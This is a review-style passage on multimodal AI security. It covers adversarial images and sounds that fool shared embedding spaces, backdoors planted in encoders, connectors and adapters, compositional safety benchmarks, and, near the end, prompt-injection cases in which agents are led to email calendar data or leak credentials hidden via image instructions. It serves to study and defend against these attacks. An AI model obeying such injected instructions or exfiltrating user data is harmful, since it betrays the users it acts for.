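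This suggests an easy fraud for the dishonest supplier, who can't type the user's question but may write the covering email that the assistant reads with the invoice. The supplier could mislead the assistant by sending a blurred scan with an email that clearly states the wrong total, without computing any perturbation. None of these studies tested an attacker, so the success rate is unknown. A sharper scan might help, but safety training probably wouldn't, because the assistant breaks no rule when it reports the wrong total.

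### Training or design

When the harmful request is in words, the evidence suggests that differences in refusal between media come mainly from training. Several current models refuse a request written in an image about as often as the typed version, and further training removes much of the gap in models that don't. People who see images and sound as new channels for an old problem expected this pattern. Li and colleagues are right that some models have this gap, but combining modalities doesn't seem to make it unavoidable.

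Model design may still affect how well safety training carries over. A blank image changes how often many models refuse, even though it contains no request that safety training could have missed. However, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found no clear shift in the recent Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models. In tests by Pan and colleagues, training on matching examples also helped least with inputs that combined image, sound and text. Whether design matters for harmful scenes without words is an open question. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same difference between text and images in joined and natively trained models, but they didn't vary the safety training, so either design or gaps in that training could explain their result.

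An experiment could settle whether training or model design causes the safety gap between text and other media. It would train copies of one joined model and one natively trained model to refuse the same harmful requests and answer the same harmless lookalikes, using only text for some copies and every modality for others. If training in every modality closed the gap in both designs without making the models refuse more harmless requests, training would be the cause. If a gap remained, design would be at least partly responsible.

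## Whether modality alignment and fusion are entry points

In a survey that calls for a new threat model, Li and colleagues write that threats to a multimodal model can be "injected internally", at the stages that align and combine the modalities. Taken literally, this means an attacker can attack those stages without going through an input such as a photograph or a question. Most of the attacks they cite, however, begin with an altered input or tampering during training.

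### Where an attack enters and where the damage occurs

An entry point is where an attacker can put something into the system, and the affected stage is where processing goes wrong. If a doctored photograph makes the assistant misread an invoice, the entry point is the upload form, while the affected stage may be the encoder, the connector or the language model.

Suppose the supplier changes the photograph from $X_1$ to $X_1 + \delta$. The encoder's vectors then change by

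$$\Delta Z_1 = E_1(X_1 + \delta) - E_1(X_1)$$

The supplier can change $\Delta Z_1$ only through $\delta$. A picture that stays within the budget can produce only some changes to the vectors, and finding a useful one takes a copy of the encoder, a similar encoder or many queries. Someone who could write into the model's memory while it was running could choose $\Delta Z_1$ freely, without a picture. Gupta and colleagues gave their attacker that power when they attacked the connector's output vectors, so their success is little evidence of what the supplier can do.

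Jain and colleagues list attacks on fusion as a separate type and say some attacks "directly perturb" the combined vectors. In their formal definition, however, the attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each input $X_i$, and there is no term for a change to $Z_i$ or $Z$. By that definition, an attack on fusion changes the inputs in order to affect fusion.

A company can use entry points to decide whom to distrust and what to check, and affected stages to work out where signs of an attack might appear. An outsider could reach modality alignment or fusion by at least five routes.

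| Route | Who could use it | What they change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | Anyone whose picture, sound or video the model processes | The input |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes material that developers collect, or who labels it for them | Training examples |
| Reused encoder or connector | Whoever trains, fine-tunes or distributes the part | The model's parameters |
| Search index of vectors | Anyone who can add a file to the collection | A stored file, and so its vector |
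| Processing before encoding | Anyone who can supply a file | The file, with the processing in mind |

Ordinary input is the attack route most accessible to strangers. The attacker may not even need an account. Sadasivan et al. (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, found that sounds played through the air could affect other people's use of a voice assistant, and that background noise designed to degrade its answers made them much worse.

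### How a picture can pass for unrelated words

Some encoders place several modalities in a shared space of vectors, called an embedding space, where the vectors for a photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking are close together. Programs that use the space compare only the vectors, so they can't check whether a vector that means "dog" came from a photograph of a dog.

Zhang and colleagues gave the first full account of how to exploit this. The attack is easy partly because even correctly matched inputs have low similarity. In ImageBind, an open model that covers images, text, sound and thermal images, the average cosine similarity was only 0.29 between a photograph and its correct label, compared with 0.09 between a photograph and a random label. Contrastive training teaches a model to place a caption closer to its own picture than to other pictures, which doesn't require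 the two to be very close.

An attacker can raise the similarity much further by optimising it directly. When Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the similarity between the picture and a label of their choice rose to 0.57. At 16/255, a common limit in this research, it reached 0.96, far higher than the similarity between unaltered pictures and their own labels. A classifier that picked the nearest label chose the attacker's label 93 per cent of the time at 1/255 and every time from 4/255 upwards.

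The attack also worked between modalities that the developers had never paired in training. ImageBind's training included no recordings paired with text, yet an attacker could alter a recording so that the model matched it to any chosen text. With thermal pictures, the attack made the model classify every person as a street and every street as a person.

A filter for harmful text would not catch these inputs, because the attacker's words never appear as text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an app that describes photographs aloud to blind users. The app accepts no typed input, but an attacker could still choose a target sentence and upload a picture whose vector matches the sentence's.

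They tested attackers with four levels of access: the encoder itself, similar encoders, queries to the encoder, or both similar encoders and queries. Attackers with only similar encoders succeeded only when those encoders were closely related to the target. Pictures built on one version of CLIP fooled ImageBind, which is based on that version, every time, but fooled AudioCLIP only 1 per cent of the time. Using two versions together raised the success rate against AudioCLIP to 90 per cent, but only for a partly trained copy. The attack did not transfer to the finished model, so further training gave some protection here too.

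The 42 per cent success rate on Amazon's closed Titan encoder depended on querying it, since only 3 per cent of the pictures worked without queries. Each picture cost about \$1.08 on average, which buys about 18,000 queries at Amazon's price of \$0.00006 each. A fraudster could easily afford this, but Amazon could notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

In joined assistants, image vectors don't have to resemble the vectors of any words, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, showed that an attacker can make them do so. They started with models that already had a text backdoor, so that a certain trigger word set off planted behaviour. If $\tau$ is the vector of the trigger word and $C$ is the connector, the attacker looks for a small change to the picture such that

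$$\big[C(E_1(X_1+\delta))\big]_i \approx \tau$$

for some position $i$ in the sequence. The language model receives image and word vectors in the same sequence, so it responds as if the trigger word were there, although nobody typed it. This worked on versions of LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma.

The experiment is good evidence that behaviour learned from text can be set off through the space that the connector feeds. It is weaker evidence of a danger from outsiders, because Wang, Yang and colleagues assume that somebody has already planted the backdoor and that the attacker knows the trigger and has all the model's parameters. Even with this access, the attacker still delivers the attack through a picture.

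### Search indexes and file processing

Many companies keep an index that stores a vector for every document, picture and recording in a collection. To answer a question, the software fetches the items whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and passes them to the language model. A supplier whose invoices go into a customer's archive adds vectors to the index without any access to the database. If one of those vectors is close to the vector of a common question, the software may retrieve the supplier's file whenever someone asks that question.

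Zhang and colleagues tested a related case in which the attacker alters the query instead of a stored item. They used recordings to search for captions. ImageBind ranked the correct caption first for only 13 per cent of genuine recordings, but it ranked the attacker's caption first for 99 per cent of moderately altered recordings. The average similarity was 0.21 for genuine pairs and 0.86 for altered ones.

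Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so an altered recording stored in an index should also outrank genuine ones when someone searches with exactly those words. But the attacker has to guess which words real users will choose. The test also used only 100 recordings, while a company's index may hold millions of items, some of which could match the question well. An attacker with permission to edit the stored vectors would face neither problem. That would literally be internal injection, but it requires a dishonest employee or a break-in, and ordinary database security covers both.

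Software usually changes a file before the encoder receives it, for example by shrinking or compressing a photograph or keeping only some frames of a video. An attacker can exploit this because the encoder processes a different version of the file from the one a person checks. Shrinking may discard most of the original pixels, so an attacker can design a picture that looks different once shrunk. The attacker needs no access beyond supplying a file, but must know or guess how the software will process it.

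Processing can also destroy a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues added JPEG compression before the encoder, their attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent on ImageBind and 27 per cent on AudioCLIP. When they allowed for the compression in computing the pictures, the rates rose to 88 and 94 per cent. In this test, an attacker who prepared for the processing could largely overcome it, and the attack still entered through the picture.

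### Damage at different stages

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between stages in *SoundBreak*. They attacked models that answer questions about videos by altering only the soundtrack. The attacker had full access to the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success. For each attack, they computed one alteration and added it to every recording. The attacks differed in what the alteration was meant to change: the audio encoder's vectors, the attention paid to each modality, the hidden states (the vectors inside the language model's layers) or the probability of the correct answer.

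For VideoLLaMA2, the main model tested, the table gives the percentage of correct answers that each attack turned into wrong ones. The researchers computed the attacks separately for the two sets of questions.

| What the attack tried to change | General videos | Music videos |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder's vectors | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Attention to sound (increase) | 56.2 | – |
| Attention to pictures (decrease) | 18.7 | – |
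| Attention as a whole (randomise) | 17.2 | – |
| Hidden states | 15.1 | 55.3 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| All of these together | 96.0 | – |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a critical weak point. They may be right, but their figures mostly measure how useful each stage is as a target for the attacker's search, rather than how fragile it is. The success rate of the attack on the probability of the correct answer rose from 10 per cent to above 80 when they ran the search for longer. The attack on hidden states did nearly four times as well on music videos as on general ones. On general videos, its success rate rose from 15.1 per cent to 32.9 when they targeted only the first ten layers. If the figures measured fragility, attacking part of a stage should not work better than attacking all of it.

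All the attacks, including those designed to change attention, also enter as sound and pass through the audio encoder. The 56 per cent figure therefore shows that an attacker can affect how the modalities combine, but not that an attacker can start an attack at the fusion stage.

The study better supports the claim that damage crosses between modalities. The combined attack left the video and the question untouched, yet it cut accuracy on general videos from 95.6 per cent to 3.9 per cent. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. The model mostly failed to use any useful information in the pictures to correct the error.

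However, the attacks were probably easy to hear. Hussain and colleagues describe the more effective ones as having low distortion, based partly on a measure of how similar the recordings' spectrograms look. Their other measure was the signal-to-noise ratio, which was −1.77 decibels for the encoder attack. This means the added noise had about 1.5 times the energy of the original recording ($10^{0.177} \approx 1.5$). Noise that loud might cause some errors even without being optimised.

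The version that Hussain and colleagues published at ACL in July 2026 adds a fourth model and a simulation of how rooms change sound, and they report that the attacks still work under those conditions. The attacks transferred poorly to other models, but the transfer success rates come from the attack on the probability of the correct answer, which had barely worked on the original model.

### An attack designed to break modality alignment

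Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, aimed at the connector without having access to one. Their attacker alters only the picture and never queries the target. Earlier attacks of this kind typically tried to mislead a public image encoder and ignored what came after it. Li, Yang and colleagues added a stand-in for the connector, a matrix $A$ that keeps the features that image vectors and caption vectors have most in common. They then looked for a perturbation that makes

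$$\cos\big(A^{T}E_1(X_1+\delta),\; A^{T}E_2(T)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $T$ is a correct caption for the picture. A second part of the attack weakens the most distinctive features inside the encoder.

GPT-4o scored the resulting descriptions from 0 to 100 for agreement with captions written by people. The attack reduced Qwen2.5-VL's average score from 80.5 to 26.9, while the best earlier attack in the comparison reduced it to 47.2. The attack was less effective on commercial models from 2025, but still lowered GPT-5 from 84.5 to 42.1, Claude 4.5 from 81.3 to 44.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.0 to 39.1. It had less effect on answers to specific questions, where GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 62.2 per cent.

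How much of this is due to breaking modality alignment is less clear. The main comparisons are between the complete attack and earlier ones, so they don't separate the effect of the stand-in connector from that of the other improvements. The stand-in was also trained only on vectors from a public encoder pair, so it isn't a copy of any product's connector. As evidence that the attack works as intended, Li, Yang and colleagues report that it reduced the information shared by image and text vectors more than other attacks did. But they measured this in CLIP-style encoders, which don't use a connector. The attack did break the match between images and text, but it may have done so before the connector.

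Other results in the paper also point to the encoder. Larger language models were hardly more robust than small ones, while models with much larger image encoders did better. Li, Yang and colleagues explain that the language model "faithfully reasons over flawed tokens". They also tested two models whose developers had trained the image encoder to withstand perturbations. When the pictures were altered, the average score fell from 68.5 to 62.6 for one and from 68.6 to 66.9 for the other, while an ordinary model of the same family fell from 82.0 to 43.0. The protective training lowered scores on unaltered pictures by about 13 points.

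The connector may still matter. MiniGPT-4 and a version of BLIP-2 use the same type of image encoder, but under attack MiniGPT-4's score fell from 63.7 to 16.4, while BLIP-2's fell only from 77.3 to 56.1. MiniGPT-4's developers trained a single linear layer to join the parts, while BLIP-2's trained the encoder and connector together. However, BLIP-2's developers had also tuned that version to caption pictures from the dataset used in the test, which could explain its advantage.

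### Tampered parts and poisoned data

An attacker who supplies part of the model does get inside it. The parts of a joined model may come from different organisations, and a fault in any part becomes a fault in the product. Security engineers call this a supply-chain risk. Text-only models have it too, but with fewer parts to check.

Liu and Zhang's backdoored image encoder is the clearest case. Developers are exposed to such attacks because encoders are so expensive to train that most users rely on third-party ones of uncertain origin, according to *BackdoorIDS* (2026).

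Connectors can also carry backdoors. In *ProjLens* (2026), researchers poisoned the training data for LLaVA-1.5 and trained only the connector. The trigger was a visible or faint feature of the picture, such as noise over the whole image or an oil-painting style. Depending on the version, it made the model refuse an ordinary request, add a fixed phrase, describe a different picture or answer forbidden requests. The backdoors worked on 82 to 98 per cent of pictures with the trigger. The encoder and language model had not changed, so the planted behaviour must have been stored in the connector.

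This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' view of modality alignment, because the attack ends up in that stage as well as passing through it. But the attacker got in through the training data, and the poisoned examples amounted to 10 per cent of the clean ones. A contractor who labels pictures might manage that, but someone who publishes a few PDFs online and hopes that a developer collects them would not. When the researchers tried to trigger refusals with a small patch or a small area of noise, the backdoor worked less than 8 per cent of the time. They tested only one fairly old model.

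Poisoned data gives an attacker less control over an encoder than over a connector. Liu and Zhang tried two published poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured how close pictures with the trigger came to the attacker's chosen picture. The average similarity rose from 0.232 to at most 0.265, too little to make an assistant describe the wrong picture in detail, so they changed the encoder's parameters directly instead. One likely reason for the difference is that connector training pairs each picture with an answer, which an attacker who poisons the data can choose, while CLIP training only teaches the encoder which captions go with which pictures.

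A company may also hand its connector to someone else for fine-tuning. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) considers businesses that pay a service to fine-tune a model and have no control over the training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning but can change only the connector. The original connector is often public, so the company can compare it with the fine-tuned version. The researchers used this comparison to find the suspicious changes, and removing them cut the backdoor's success rate to zero. This comparison is impossible if the attacker published the only version.

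Fusion is harder to reach through a single part, since in joined models the language model performs it. The nearest equivalent to a tampered connector is a tampered LoRA adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes how a language model behaves. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that anyone can publish an adapter on a public hub. People who download it can examine its weights but cannot independently verify its training data, training procedure or author. An adapter added to a multimodal model's language model would change the layers where pictures and words mix.

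The survey is therefore right that someone who supplies a part of the system can inject a threat internally, but the supplier who sends an invoice can't. Li and colleagues' wording covers both, although a company guards against a bad part by checking where it came from and against a bad invoice by distrusting what it receives.

### Models without a separate encoder or connector

Brown and colleagues note that some recent models, including ones from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab, have no separate encoder. In the version they tested, a single linear layer, with a little rescaling, turns each image patch into a vector, and the language model does the rest of the processing. Image and text can interact from the language model's first layer.

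With such a model, an attacker can't download the encoder while the rest stays secret, or offer a developer a tampered encoder or connector to build on. They would have to tamper with the whole model or with something added to it. The other routes remain open, because the model still takes in pictures from strangers, learns from collected data and receives files that other software has resized. A search index usually has its own encoder, so removing the assistant's encoder doesn't protect the index.

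A model without a visual encoder still has to do the encoder's work. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without an encoder and found that the language model's early layers take over this work. The encoder-free models made little use of pictures at first in training, then improved suddenly. During that improvement, the share of attention that went to image vectors in one model's twelfth layer rose from 0.22 to 0.65. An altered picture could presumably mislead these early layers as it misleads an encoder. A defender would have less chance of catching the error between the two stages, because no clear boundary separates them. Neither study is about security, so this is a prediction.

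How much this matters depends on how common encoder-free models become. Chen and colleagues predict that these models will catch up with models that have encoders at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what was used to train the large model Kimi K2.5. They expect encoder-free models to take considerably longer to catch up at reading text and screens. Brown and colleagues' encoder-free models were still behind at answering questions about images with up to $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ operations of training. However, the two teams used different measures, and Brown and colleagues trained small models for an unusually long time, which Chen and colleagues expect to delay the point where encoder-free models catch up.

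An older design, Meta's Chameleon (2024), went further in removing the difference between modalities by turning images into tokens from a fixed list, much as other models do with text. Rando and colleagues still built jailbreak images for Chameleon in 2024, although these transferred poorly. The attacks worked even though a slightly altered patch often gets the same token as before, which might be expected to block small perturbations.

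If an outsider changed the vectors at modality alignment or fusion in a deployed model while every input, training example, stored file and component stayed clean, that would settle the question in Li and colleagues' favour. As a weaker test, researchers could run known attacks on models with and without encoders and restore the correct vectors at one stage at a time. This would show where each attack does its damage, but not that an attacker can enter at that stage.

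## Harm that arises only when inputs are combined

Li and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that fused safety risks, in which harmless-looking inputs do harm together, are harder to detect because they appear deeper in the model. Filters that check each input separately can miss these risks wherever they appear in the model, because each input looks harmless on its own.

### Why separate checks fail

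Suppose a user sends an assistant one of two photographs together with one of two questions.

| | "Can I light a match here?" | "What does this cost?" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Safe | Safe |
| Petrol pump | Dangerous | Safe |

A picture of petrol pumps and a question about matches can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. If an operator filters images and text separately, and blocks a message when either filter flags it, at least one filter must flag its half to stop the pair. But an image filter that flags petrol pumps also blocks a driver asking about the price, and a text filter that flags matches also blocks a cook. Better filters can't solve this, because an image filter returns the same result for a picture whatever the question is.

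Separate filters can still work if the system combines their findings better. Suppose they give the pump and the match a risk score of 1 each, and the kitchen and the price 0. A system that adds the scores and blocks totals above 1.5 classifies all four pairs correctly.

Adding scores doesn't always work, though. Imagine a petrol pump and a diesel pump, with a user who asks whether to fill a petrol car or a diesel car. The two mismatched pairs would damage the engine. Let $a$ be the score for each pump, $b$ the score for each car and $t$ the threshold. The system needs

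$$a_P + b_D > t, \qquad a_D + b_P > t, \qquad a_P + b_P \le t, \qquad a_D + b_D \le t$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a_P + a_D + b_P + b_D > 2t$, and adding the last two gives $a_P + a_D + b_P + b_D \le 2t$. No scores can satisfy both, so the system has to check which fuel goes with which car.

### How often models miss the danger

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) is an early benchmark in which every case pairs an image and a text that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. People wrote 167 of the cases, and another 102 were written with help from GPT-4o. In one case, the photograph is taken looking down from a rooftop, and the user asks for words that encourage exploring new worlds. The safety filters of two commercial services rated about 95 per cent of the inputs safe. Human judges assessed the answers of 15 models to the 167 human-written cases. GPT-4V did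 best, with 53.3 per cent of its answers judged safe, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on this benchmark, so the researchers also recorded whether answers were useful. GPT-4o's answers were safe in 50.9 per cent of cases and both safe and useful in 46.7 per cent.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also includes safe pairs, which make up half of the 1,960 pairs in its benchmark, MSSBench. In the 1,200 chat pairs, the same question appears with a picture that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous. For example, a question about how to practise running might come with a picture of a clear path or of a cliff edge. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.0 per cent overall. The models mostly answered as if the picture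 made no difference. On the chat pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 94.8 per cent of the safe situations but only 43.5 per cent of the dangerous ones, and GPT-4o to 98.8 and 19.8 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also investigated why models failed. Asking for an explicit safety judgment helped models recognise danger but also made them more likely to judge safe situations dangerous. For household robot tasks, the researchers had one copy of a model decide what to check in the picture and a second copy judge whether the task was safe. Claude scored 62.1 per cent this way, 76.3 per cent when told what to check, and 83.6 per cent when told what the picture showed. Many of the failures therefore came from overlooking or misreading an important detail.

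### Correct about each part, wrong about the pair

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tested 17 models on 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a text. People rated each image, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, and the benchmark compared the models' ratings with the human ratings. Models were right about 90 per cent of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20 to 55 per cent of the time when a safe image and a safe text made an unsafe pair.

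That range probably rests on few examples. The published figures on agreement between raters include only 126 comparisons for this combination, which would mean about 42 examples if each had three raters. With so few, an accuracy of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points. In most of the benchmark's unsafe pairs, raters considered at least one part borderline or unsafe by itself, so a strict filter could catch some of them, but it would also block harmless messages.

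Palaskar and colleagues report that in 34 per cent of errors on pairs, the model had rated both parts correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 65 per cent of pairs, and at that accuracy this share would mean about 12 such errors per 100 pairs. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the models fail to combine information from the two parts, and that weak image encoders can't explain these errors.

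This conclusion is too strong, because a model can correctly rate a photograph of a petrol station as safe without detecting the pump, and may therefore miss the danger of lighting a match there. Some of the errors are also debatable, since the human raters agreed with each other only 54 per cent of the time when two borderline parts made an unsafe pair. The 34 per cent therefore probably includes errors of perception and disputed labels as well as failures to combine information.

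### Good scores from one input

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a detector could do well on each of five public benchmarks, including MSSBench, using only the image. In the chat part of MSSBench, every picture appears with more than one question, but its label is the same whichever question it appears with. A detector can therefore learn, for example, that pictures of cliffs are dangerous and ignore the question.

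The audit measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random dangerous example a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors that used only the image reached 0.88 and 0.90 on unseen MSSBench pictures. The benchmark from *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) did worse, because simple colour statistics distinguished its safe and unsafe examples perfectly, even though human raters had checked each image, text and pair separately.

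These shortcuts make future improvements in scores hard to interpret, especially if developers train on similar examples. They don't explain the low scores that Zhou and colleagues found, since using the shortcuts would have raised a model's score.

To remove the shortcuts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built 600 groups with the same structure as the kitchen and the petrol pump. Each group combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to do something and a request to describe something, and only one of the four pairs is dangerous. An image-only detector gives the same score to both pairs with the hazardous scene, so at best the dangerous pair ties for first place and the detector picks it half the time. The dangerous pair then scores higher than two of the safe pairs and ties with the third, which limits the AUC to $(1 + 1 + \tfrac12)/3 = \tfrac56$, or about 0.83.

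The researchers then trained simple detectors on the internal vectors of two open models. In the middle layers, the detectors ranked the dangerous pair first in 95.8 per cent of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0 per cent for SmolVLM2. So someone with access to a model's internals can find signs of at least some combined dangers, which qualifies Li and colleagues' claim that these threats are harder to detect.

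However, detectors did nearly as well when the model had processed the image and the text separately, at 93.0 and 85.9 per cent. As with the match and the pump, adding two separate scores is enough for most of the task, so the experiment is weak evidence about fusion. A version based on the two fuels would be a stricter test. In the last layer examined, just before the model answers, the detectors' success fell to 83.1 and 55.6 per cent. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether the models' own answers were safe. They found that image-based detectors trained on one public benchmark did little better than chance on another, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.67.

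### Backdoors with a trigger in each input

Walmer and colleagues describe a backdoor with two triggers, one in the picture and one in the question. The attacker supplies the finished model but can't alter its image component, which comes from a trusted source. Checking where that component came from would help against a poisoned encoder, but doesn't help here. In the most effective version, the question trigger alone set off the backdoor only 1.1 per cent of the time, and the picture trigger alone less than 0.3 per cent. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

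Someone who tests pictures and questions separately would probably never find this backdoor. With 1,000 candidate triggers for each input, separate testing takes 2,000 trials, while testing every pair takes a million.

Walmer and colleagues assembled 840 clean and backdoored models and tried to tell them apart by the weights in their last layer. This barely worked, whether the backdoors had two triggers (AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60) or one (0.53 to 0.61), so the second trigger doesn't explain the poor results.

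*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes a later method called TIJO, which tries to reconstruct at the same time the picture trigger and the text trigger that together set off the backdoor. On the models Walmer and colleagues had released, TIJO raised the AUC for detecting two-trigger backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. It requires access to the model's internals, and the models it was tested on are several years old.

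Newer models can also learn backdoors of this kind. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models including Qwen2.5-VL and found that triggers placed in both the image and the text worked almost every time for most of the planted behaviours. Text triggers alone were about as reliable, while some kinds of image trigger rarely worked. A high success rate with both triggers therefore doesn't show that the model needs both.

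### Dangers without an attacker

Unlike a planted backdoor, the accident at the petrol pump can happen without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues designed MSSBench around ordinary users who don't realise that their situation is dangerous. In such cases the assistant misunderstands the situation, and the user gets hurt.

An attacker can exploit the same error by putting half of a harmful request in a picture and half in the text. The attacker could also supply only one half and wait for an honest user to supply the other. The benchmarks don't show how often this would succeed, because none of them tested an attacker searching for pairs that work. In the AI-assisted part of *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, 2,000 images yielded 102 usable cases, about 5 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the effort involved. However, the researchers were selecting for quality and difficulty, and an attacker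 may need only one pair.

Text-only assistants have this problem too. A user can mention being at a petrol station in one message and ask about lighting a match in the next, and a filter that checks each message separately will miss the danger. Adding an image doesn't always worsen the problem. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) compared conversations that included an image with text-only versions of the same information, and stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were more alert to danger when they had the image.

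This supports the view that multimodal models have inherited an old problem. The usual remedy of distrusting instructions from third parties doesn't solve it, because the picture of the pump contains no instruction and both the picture and the question come from the user.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have improved at recognising dangerous pairs when asked to classify them. Palaskar and colleagues ran a version of their test in which borderline pairs counted as safe, and reported F1, which combines the share of unsafe pairs a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 33 per cent of the pairs are unsafe, so a program that called every pair unsafe would score about 49.

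| Rater | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6 |
| Human raters | 91.0 |

Reasoning before answering may have contributed to the improvement, but it isn't enough. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open reasoning model, scored only 51.9. It scored 99.8 on MSTS, where every prompt is dangerous and a model isn't penalised for flagging everything. Prompting models to analyse the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's score on the three-way rating task from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3.

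A model that can recognise a dangerous pair of inputs may still answer it. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusals of borderline pairs fell from 62.4 to 10.4 per cent, but its refusals of unsafe pairs also fell, from 90.8 to 53.9 per cent. They interpret this as a shift in the model's threshold for refusing. That is mostly right, but the model also became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, as the separation measure $d'$ rose from about 1.0 to 1.4.

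The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, so it doesn't show how well current models do. A fair test of them would need pictures that differ only in the hazard, such as the 60 pairs that *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses to trace how models reach safety verdicts. If an AI model grades the answers, it also needs a description of the hazard. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) gives its judge a written one, since the judge might otherwise miss the same hazard as the model it is grading.

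## Attacks on deployed assistants, agents and robots

If a chatbot misjudges a petrol pump, its bad advice causes harm only if a person acts on it. An agent, meaning a model that can also click, run commands or send messages, may cause harm directly.

The evidence about attacks on deployed assistants, agents and robots comes in four grades. In an *incident*, an attack caused someone a loss. In an *attempt*, a real attacker set a trap, but nobody has shown that it worked. In a *demonstration*, researchers successfully attacked a product that people use. In an *experiment*, researchers tested attacks under conditions they set up themselves.

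### Attempts on GitHub and the open web

The most detailed count of attempts covers GitHub, the website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects now let AI agents sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that those agents read. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that the project itself ran. One in five included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project.

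Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, or about eight, and no attack worked once software had stripped out the hidden comments. The replay doesn't show that the attacks harmed any project. The search covered only hidden text, so it doesn't show how many people have tried the same kind of attack with a picture.

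Two searches of the wider web, both from April 2026, had similar limits. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google examined a collection of two to three billion web pages a month but left out social media, while the security company Forcepoint searched for phrases typical of these attacks. Google found sites that tried to vandalise the computers of people using AI assistants. It did not find "significant amounts of advanced attacks", as quoted in Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026).

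Searching for phrases can also mislead. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data this way, 116 of their 123 candidates were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports its first observed case of someone evading an AI system that reviews advertisements. This is the closest thing to an incident in these records. The page Unit 42 found shows that someone tried, but showing that the attack worked would also require a record of the system's decision.

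The recorded attempts mostly use text, as critics of unrealistic threat models would predict. But this may partly reflect how people searched, since at least the GitHub count and any search for phrases would have missed an instruction inside an image.

### Demonstrations with pictures

Researchers have shown that attacks through images work on real products. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes a report by the security team at Brave, a browser company, about instructions hidden in screenshots that Comet and other AI browsers read. These assistants can act inside accounts where the user is already signed in. Brave warned that just summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker take money or private data, though this warning does not report an actual theft.

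Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) demonstrated an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for programmers. The user uploads an ordinary-looking picture, and instructions appear when the software shrinks it. The tool doesn't display the shrunken version, so the user never sees them. In the demonstration, the model used a connected service to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack depended on the service's default settings, which approved every action without asking the user.

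This demonstration has features of both sides in the dispute between readable text and computed perturbations. The attacker has to compute the pixels but needs no surrogate model, because the target model receives plain words.

In July 2026, an academic team, the ASSET Research Group, demonstrated an attack on coding tools that open images, described in Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). The attacker proposes a change to a project that adds a harmless-looking PNG image and a text file telling AI agents to follow the conventions in the image. A human reviewer is likely to read the text file and skip the image. If the project accepts the change, an agent working on a later, unrelated task may open the image, read secret credentials and write them into the code in disguised form.

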